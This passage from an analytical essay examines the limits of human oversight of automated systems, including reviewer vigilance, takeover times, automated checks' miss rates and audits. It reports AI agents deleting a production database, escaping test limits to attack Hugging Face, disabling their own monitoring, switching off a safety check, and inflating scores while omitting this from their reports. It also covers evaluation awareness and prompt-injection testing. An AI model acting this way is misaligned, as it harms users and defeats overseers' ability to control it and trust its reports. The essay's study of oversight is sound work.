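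Planted cases may be most useful for measuring how well a reviewer detects dangerous commands. If a company slips 20 harmless imitations of such commands into a month's requests and its reviewer stops three, the company knows that it can't rely on her as a safeguard and needs something else in her place. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish a detection rate of 70 percent from one of 80, but more than enough to distinguish 15 percent from 80. Without such a test, the company has only her approval rate, which would be almost the same whether she caught every dangerous command or none.

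### Limits on workload

Anthropic's figures suggest limiting a sitting to about 50 requests. At 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with the best screen, 50 requests take 27 minutes, close to the half hour after which Mackworth's watchers did worse. The agreement is partly luck because the tasks were different, but a company could use this limit as a starting point.

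Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that the limit on requests should apply to a sitting or a single task rather than a month. A reviewer with 1,000 requests spread over four weeks may cope better than one with 200 in an afternoon. The right limit will also vary between people and kinds of request. In Turan's simulation, doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 nearly halves the share of dangerous actions that get through at the best setting, so a company that sets the limit wrongly could lose most of the benefit. It can look for the right limit by planting test cases among the requests and checking when the reviewer starts to miss more of them.

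The company must also decide what happens to the 51st request. Letting it through without review protects the reviewer but leaves the database exposed, while holding it for review delays the agent. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time before a reviewer responded to an agent's change rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, which may mean that a backlog was forming. One person who makes 50 careful decisions per half hour, with half-hour breaks in between, gets through about 400 requests in an eight-hour day, and an agent can produce that many in a morning.

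## Whether a person can step in before the harm is done

Even an overseer whose attention never lapses can be too late. She prevents the harm only if four lengths of time fit inside a fifth:

detection + understanding + decision + effect < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Detection is the time the overseer takes to notice that something is wrong, understanding is the time to work out what it is, and decision is the time to choose a response. Effect is the delay before the response changes what the machine does. If a pause button takes ten seconds to stop a distant server, those ten seconds add to the total response time.

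The table shows this calculation for three machines. A car travelling at about 45 miles per hour is 5.6 seconds away from a pedestrian. A trading program is losing about $10 million a minute, and its owner can bear to lose about $10 million but not much more. A coding agent is deleting a company's database, which takes nine seconds. The speeds come from real accidents, and an asterisk marks figures assumed for illustration.

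| | Detection + understanding + decision | Effect | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.7 s (average from experiments) | 1.1 s | 3.8 s | 5.6 s |
| Trading program | 30 s + 10 min + 2 min* | 10 s* | nearly 13 min | 1 min* |
| Coding agent | 5 s + 10 s + 3 s* | 2 s* | 20 s | 9 s |

For the car, the effect time is how long before the collision full braking must begin. Only the driver has enough time to step in, and only if she is watching the road. The trader spends most of her time trying to understand the fault. She would not need to understand it if she had a rule for when to disconnect the program, and could then finish in 50 seconds: 30 to notice, 10 to decide and 10 to disconnect.

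### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured human reaction times most thoroughly in automated driving. Takeover time runs from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the overall average as 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79.

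The longest times don't mean that drivers couldn't have reacted faster. In the experiment with an average of 19.8 seconds, drivers were given a 60-second countdown. In another, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't looking at something else or holding a device, and when they had already practised a takeover. Warnings by sound or vibration also helped. Age had no consistent effect.

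Drivers who are given more time to respond use part of it before they start. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average to respond, and drivers with seven took 3.04, so the slower response used nearly half of the four extra seconds. They generally drove better afterwards. But Liang and colleagues report that the benefit of extra time levels off, and that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

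An average is a poor basis for a safety limit, because some drivers take much longer than most. The measure also stops at the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees, whether or not it was correct. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that a safe takeover also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. One review in the meta-analysis considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested ten.

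Nearly all these studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, but the drivers were probably professional testers who expected trouble.

Drivers have also practised braking and steering for years, an advantage that most overseers of AI lack. Someone watching a coding agent has to read a command and think about what it will do, so she would probably need longer than 2.7 seconds.

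### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

| Time before impact | What happened |
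|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looked down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

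The car could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if full braking had begun about 1.1 seconds before impact, based on the local police's estimate of how hard it could brake on that road. If the operator could see the pedestrian as early as the radar did, she had about four and a half seconds to react and start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator looked up at about the point when the car could no longer stop in time.

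She could react quickly enough when the car prompted her. Nineteen minutes earlier, it had warned her that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, close to the average in the experiments. Without a prompt, she had to detect the danger herself, but she had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down and had glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

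The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to help. The shortest average takeover time in any of the 129 studies was more than three times as long. Without the one-second wait, the alert could have come 1.2 seconds before impact, still too late for most drivers. Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, but the car alerted her only after the software had detected the emergency.

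### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital had much longer to act, and its staff noticed the problem almost at once. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains how Knight lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

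One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician updating the program missed one of its eight servers. The old code on that server could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

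Senior staff saw an unusual number of positions building up when the market opened. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the fault, starting an hour and a half earlier, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Finding the cause was harder. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While the program kept sending orders, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to make the same mistake as the eighth.

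Knight's staff could have disconnected the program without finding the cause. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the damage to about $51 million. But disconnecting a program that handles at least one percent of American share trading is expensive if the fault turns out to be small, and whoever orders it has to justify the decision. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

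### Trading halts

An automatic halt stops the machine before anyone understands the problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

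Stock exchanges use the same idea for the whole market. In the United States, trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, it stops for the day. Traders can use the pause to cancel faulty orders, check the news and decide what to do.

A halt needs a trigger that a computer can measure, such as a price or the size of a position, and the trigger has to match the fault. A fall in the whole market would have been a poor trigger for Knight's error, because the firm was selling nearly as much as it was buying. For some harms, there may be no suitable measure. Nothing measurable changes when an agent's summary leaves out an important fact, or when the next file it deletes is a contract.

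The machine also needs to be able to stop safely. When a market halts, investors keep what they held. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash, and Waymo's waiting cars blocked traffic in San Francisco. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave customers with no working copy. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions after the orders stopped.

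Trading halts can also make people hurry. Chinese exchanges introduced them in January 2016, used them on two of the first four trading days and then abandoned them. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in.

### Approving targets at speed

The speed gap shouldn't matter when a machine has to wait for approval, because nothing happens until somebody answers. But commanders can still demand answers faster than anyone can properly give them. The approver then has less time for each decision and may stop trying to understand it.

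In Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Israeli intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom software had marked as a militant before authorising a bombing in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. They said nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind the software's choice. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and says its analysts must verify targets independently.

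If the officers' account is accurate, they spent 20 seconds on a decision to kill someone, less than the 33 seconds Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent, with the best screen, deciding whether to email an attachment. Twenty seconds allows very little judgement, whatever one thinks of the moral case for human approval.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was also fast, but there is less public evidence about how its strikes were approved. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how carefully anyone checked a particular strike, because ten teams sharing the work equally would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war.

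One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

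Amodei's reply addresses who decides, but not how much time and information that person has. Someone approving a strike using an outdated record can confirm that the building matches the record without learning that it is a school. To find out, she would need time to get a recent image or call somebody who knows the area.

### Nine seconds and twelve days

Coding agents can cause serious damage faster than people can react. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says the agent also deleted the backups, and that it did all this in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

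Someone who needed 20 seconds to intervene would have been too late. Even a much faster person might have failed, because stopping the agent doesn't necessarily cancel a request it has already sent. Railway later recovered all the data, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog, but that didn't undo the 30 hours of lost business.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. One person spending 33 seconds on each action would have needed 161 hours to review them all.

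The main dates come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*:

- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- 9 July: The attack on Hugging Face began.
- 13 July: The attack ended.
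- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible.
- 18–19 July: OpenAI employees began to see signs that an agent had escaped its test restrictions.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

According to The Decoder, a week or more passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company didn't make the connection until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

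The June alert came twelve days before the attack, so reaction speed wasn't the main problem. OpenAI's staff noticed something but misjudged how serious it was. They were testing hacking skills, so they probably expected some suspicious activity. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, but OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

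Hugging Face's own staff and AI agents stopped the attack on its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI analysis of the attacker's log took hours instead of the usual days. The intruder had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, so the company arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. But a responder can still misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

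### Building in delay

Defenders of human oversight can reply that organisations don't have to accept the machine's pace. They can make actions reversible, release changes in stages and limit how fast the machine works, so that a person has longer to act.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway held deletions requested through its website for 48 hours but carried out deletions requested by a program at once. The agent's request was of the second kind, so the delay didn't apply. Abdelwahab says Railway now holds both kinds for 48 hours. If it had done so earlier, PocketOS would have had two days to reverse the deletion instead of nine seconds.

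Holding deleted data takes storage, and it makes customers wait when they want their personal records gone immediately. Automated scripts may also depend on instant deletion. And a company can't hold back everything an agent does, because some actions, such as leaking a secret, can't be undone.

A speed limit would give the office manager watching her file-cleaning agent more time to react. If the agent handled one file a second instead of twenty, deleting the 300 contracts would take five minutes instead of 15 seconds, long enough for her to read a few file names and press pause. But the whole job would take 11 hours instead of 33 minutes, and because she would have to stay alert throughout, her attention would be more likely to lapse.

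Releasing a change in stages lets a company find a fault while few people depend on the new version. It works only if each stage includes real use and somebody checks the result. Knight copied its new code to a few servers at a time over several days, but the trading programme that needed the code didn't start until 1 August, so the early stages probably didn't test the kind of order that caused the trouble. The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed that Knight had missed a server.

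A company that slows its AI systems down also loses some of the speed it wanted from them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Axios reported in August that OpenAI was still pausing some work and had delayed the release of its Astra model. If competitors don't accept similar delays, a company has a reason to shorten its own.

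Delaying an urgent action can be dangerous. Deleting a database can wait two days, but braking for a pedestrian or cancelling a stolen password can't. Uber made its self-driving car wait one second before emergency braking because the company worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The wait was supposed to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but it used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the crash. Uber later changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision.

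Even a long delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers couldn't run their businesses without its database, so they would have noticed within minutes that it was gone. But nobody had opened the contracts in "Misc 2019" for five years. If the agent moves them to a holding area for thirty days before they are deleted, the company may not miss them until a lawyer asks for one two years later.

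## Whether limits set in advance and automated checks hold

The contracts in "Misc 2019" would have survived if the office manager had written a rule that covered them, if an automated check had stopped the agent, or if she had searched the holding area properly within thirty days. Under command-level oversight nobody follows the individual actions, so preventing losses depends on limits, checks and audits. If one of them fails, another may still prevent the loss, but not if they all miss the mistake for the same reason.

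### Why an instruction leaves its scope open

Someone who asks a colleague to "clean up the branches" hasn't said which branches she means or what to do with one that holds someone's unfinished work. The colleague can fill these gaps from experience, because he knows whose branches they are and may remember the last time somebody lost a week's work. An agent has to fill them using only the request and whatever it finds on the computer.

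A longer instruction helps less than one might expect, because the added words need interpreting too. If the office manager protects "legal documents", the agent must still decide whether a scan with no title is one. The manager would also have to foresee the methods an agent might choose. Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its internal log of incidents. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Another agent met a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials. A third failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with the check switched off. No user had forbidden these actions, presumably because they hadn't thought of them.

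In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to do things nobody had intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A designer can respond by treating whatever the user didn't mention as forbidden. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, largely takes this approach. Its rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they count "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. But the check still has to work out what the user did mention from her messages, which are the only evidence of what she wanted and are often vague. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's actions and none of the user's messages. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

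Delegation can hide how vague the user's request was. A lead agent may turn "clean up old branches" into an order to a second agent to delete forty named branches. A check that covers only the second agent would treat this order as a precise request from the user. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the lead agent hands over the work, because the check can still detect at that point that the lead agent, not the user, picked the forty branches.

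Limits on access avoid most of these problems because they hold however the agent interprets its instructions, but somebody has to set them up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so nothing enforced this clearly stated limit.

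A company can also set limits only on the agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company that lets its purchasing agent negotiate with a supplier's agent can cap what its own agent spends, but it can't limit what the supplier's agent does with the information it receives.

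### How often the check is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published auto mode's error rates on two sets of real actions. The first contained 52 cases in which an agent had overreached, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The check let through about nine of them (17 percent). The second contained 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and the check wrongly blocked about 40 of them (0.4 percent).

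The check missed nine of 52 cases, but the sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only overreach that somebody noticed. If people and the check tend to miss the same things, the true rate is higher.

Anthropic could have lowered the check's miss rate by accepting more interruptions. The table applies the published rates to a hypothetical 100,000 actions, 100 of which overreach, and compares the quick first stage alone with the first stage followed by the slower second stage.

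| | Overreaching actions let through (of 100) | Ordinary actions blocked (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 7 | about 8,500 |
| Both stages | 17 | about 400 |

The second stage lets ten more bad actions through and avoids about 8,100 wrong blocks. That seems a reasonable trade for everyday coding, where a wrong block usually means the agent has to try once more, but it would be a poor one for an agent that moves money. Even with both stages, only 83 of about 483 blocks would be correct, so a person reviewing them would mostly see false alarms.

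In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. In one case, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as consent to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history, though the user hadn't mentioned force-pushing. In others, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

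The agent takes "clean up" to cover more than the user meant, and the check may make the same mistake because it relies on the same instruction. Making the check better at recognising danger would do little in these cases, because it had already recognised the danger.

This may be why artificial tests give lower miss rates. The check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 generated attempts to send private data to outsiders, and 11 percent of the commands in the experiment with hired testers. Researchers who write a test case usually make it dangerous whatever the user has said, so there is little consent to misjudge. (The tests also used different versions of the check, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.)

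Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode, but this is little evidence for auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even with the permission checks switched off. The same evaluation gives better evidence for automated checks in general from a competitor's product. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with OpenAI's automated review, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

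### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the main evidence of how much harm gets through in ordinary use, which error rates on chosen cases don't measure. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity it tested.

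These percentages cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If Anthropic's safety systems flag one kind of session more readily, comparing the percentages can mislead in either direction. For example, the systems might flag 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 3,000 of a million auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. The flagged sessions would then include 63 harmful manual sessions (6.3 percent of 1,000) and 72 harmful auto mode sessions (2.4 percent of 3,000), making auto mode slightly worse per session despite its lower percentage. If the numbers of flagged sessions were reversed, auto mode's advantage would be far larger than the published percentages suggest. Neither percentage includes harm that the safety systems didn't flag.

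The AI grader scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second score depends on judging consent, and misjudging consent is the check's most common mistake. A grader that made the same mistake would record the force-push as requested, and the session would drop out of the 2.4 percent. Some manually approved sessions would drop out too, but probably fewer, because the harmful actions that get past auto mode are disproportionately the ones where consent is easy to misread. People could measure the effect by regrading a sample without knowing which mode each session used.

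The comparison still gives no sign that manual approval protects people better, but it can't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### When two checks miss the same cases

An obvious remedy for a check that misses things is to add another. If two checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent, or 10 actions in 1,000. If they fail on exactly the same actions, both miss 10 percent, or 100 in 1,000, and the second check has added nothing. In general:

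share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The last term matters most, but a company can't get it from the second check's overall record. A check that catches 90 percent of all dangerous actions might catch almost none of those that the first check missed. The hired testers, for example, did worse than usual on the commands that auto mode had missed. To find the term, a company has to run both checks on the same known cases and count the ones that get past both.

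Two AI models are likely to share some errors if they come from the same developer, were trained on similar data or are given the same information. Giving them different information should help. Auto mode's check never receives the agent's explanations, so it can catch a harmful action even if the agent conceals its reasons. A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch cases where the actions look innocent but the reasoning reveals a harmful plan. Anthropic regards the two as complementary.

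Neither arrangement settles what the user meant "clean up the PR" to include. A third or fourth model reading the same sentence would also have to guess. The user knows, and she can answer a question such as "Do you want me to overwrite the shared history?" in a few seconds. For this kind of error, asking her once is probably more useful than adding several more checks, provided the system detects the ambiguity and asks.

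### How late an audit can be

Audits work best on errors that are frequent and do little harm. If an agent keeps filing invoices under the wrong supplier, a weekly review will show the pattern, somebody can change the rule, and little is lost. Audits are much less useful to someone harmed by a single serious mistake.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 50. An auditor who opens 200 at random will find one of the 50 on average, and the other 49 people will still be without their money. The auditor can use a random sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but will miss most of the people it harmed. To find them, the office needs complaints and appeals, or a search through every case.

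A search meant to cover every case can also miss some. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four security incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a group of them. Anthropic found that group in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The group contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

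Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Human review at one minute each would have taken more than 150,000 hours, so only an AI reviewer was practical. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. That is good evidence that those transcripts contain no more incidents of this kind. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of problems, because the first scan wasn't looking for them and because Claude may miss problems in a transcript that another Claude model missed while acting.

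METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reason for optimism about monitoring. METR scored each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 incidents, the agent did both to some degree. But it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 if somebody had applied it.

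The catalogue predates the cases that OpenAI described in October, and the conditions for monitoring agents may be getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as including both tracking agents while they work and working out afterwards what happened in an incident. They report, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

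### Reports and tests that flatter the AI

Most people in command will read an agent's report rather than its transcript. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that compared agents' reports with their transcripts. Epoch gave two AI models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the published technique. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

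The models' own reports would have given a better impression. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so repeating a useless method often enough and keeping the best result will look like an improvement. If chance typically moves the score by one point (a standard deviation of one), the best of ten runs will on average be about a point and a half above the true value. The transcripts indicate that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

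Owen and Bye add that the reports weren't directly untrue about the techniques. They described the techniques in detail but left out that they did little, already existed, or both. An auditor who verified every sentence could still reach the wrong conclusion. Epoch's researchers had to check all the results themselves, which reduced the value of having the AI do the work. This was only one task, and the models could be expected to struggle with it, but a command-level overseer depends most on honest reporting when the work has gone badly.

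A different weakness of tests before release is that the model may suspect it is being tested. Suspicion may not change what a model does, but Anthropic looked for signs that it did, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum user cheema (2026), cites the results. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

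The objection is fair, because whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior could change what a good test result means. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test cases and misbehaves in 10 of the 1,000, an overall rate of 1 percent. If all ten happened among the 40 cases where it suspected nothing, its rate in those is 25 percent, and those may be the cases most like ordinary use. If suspicion makes no difference, 1 percent is the right figure. Testers can't tell which is true from the overall rate alone.

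A company can also test its safeguards through control evaluations, in which testers imitate a misbehaving agent to see whether the monitoring catches it. In 2026, outside testers using this approach found gaps in a leading laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

### What the defenders compare it with

People who favour command-level oversight can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that having users approve each action would work better. A check that misses 17 percent of overreaching actions compares poorly with an attentive expert, but few users are experts who still read carefully after hundreds of prompts. The hired testers missed far more of the planted commands than auto mode did.

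Anthropic's own account of who benefits is roughly right. It calls the 17 percent miss rate a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but says the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. So the defence succeeds for routine work, where almost nobody reads carefully, but it doesn't cover the few actions for which a company really could give a competent person the time and information to decide.

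They also argue that people can revise limits after each failure. A new rule applies to every session once it takes effect, while an approver who learns to be wary of a certain command becomes more careful only in her own decisions. Auto mode's check now looks at whether code is going to a public or private destination before the agent sends it, since the same command can be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. It also looks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

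Some evidence suggests that such revisions also help against new attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set that the check had missed. Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the original had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so these results provide little evidence about misread instructions, for which Anthropic had found no good fix in March.

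Revising limits can also mean pausing the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in one of its security tests took action against real people in July 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. On 1 October, less than three months after the incident, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. A hospital or a payments company could not pause as easily as a research institute can.

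All of this works only if somebody discovers the failure and the organisation can bear it once. After losing the 300 contracts, the office manager would add a rule about signed documents, and the next agent would probably leave such files alone. But the rule wouldn't bring back the contracts or protect a folder of old building plans that nobody has thought about since 2019.
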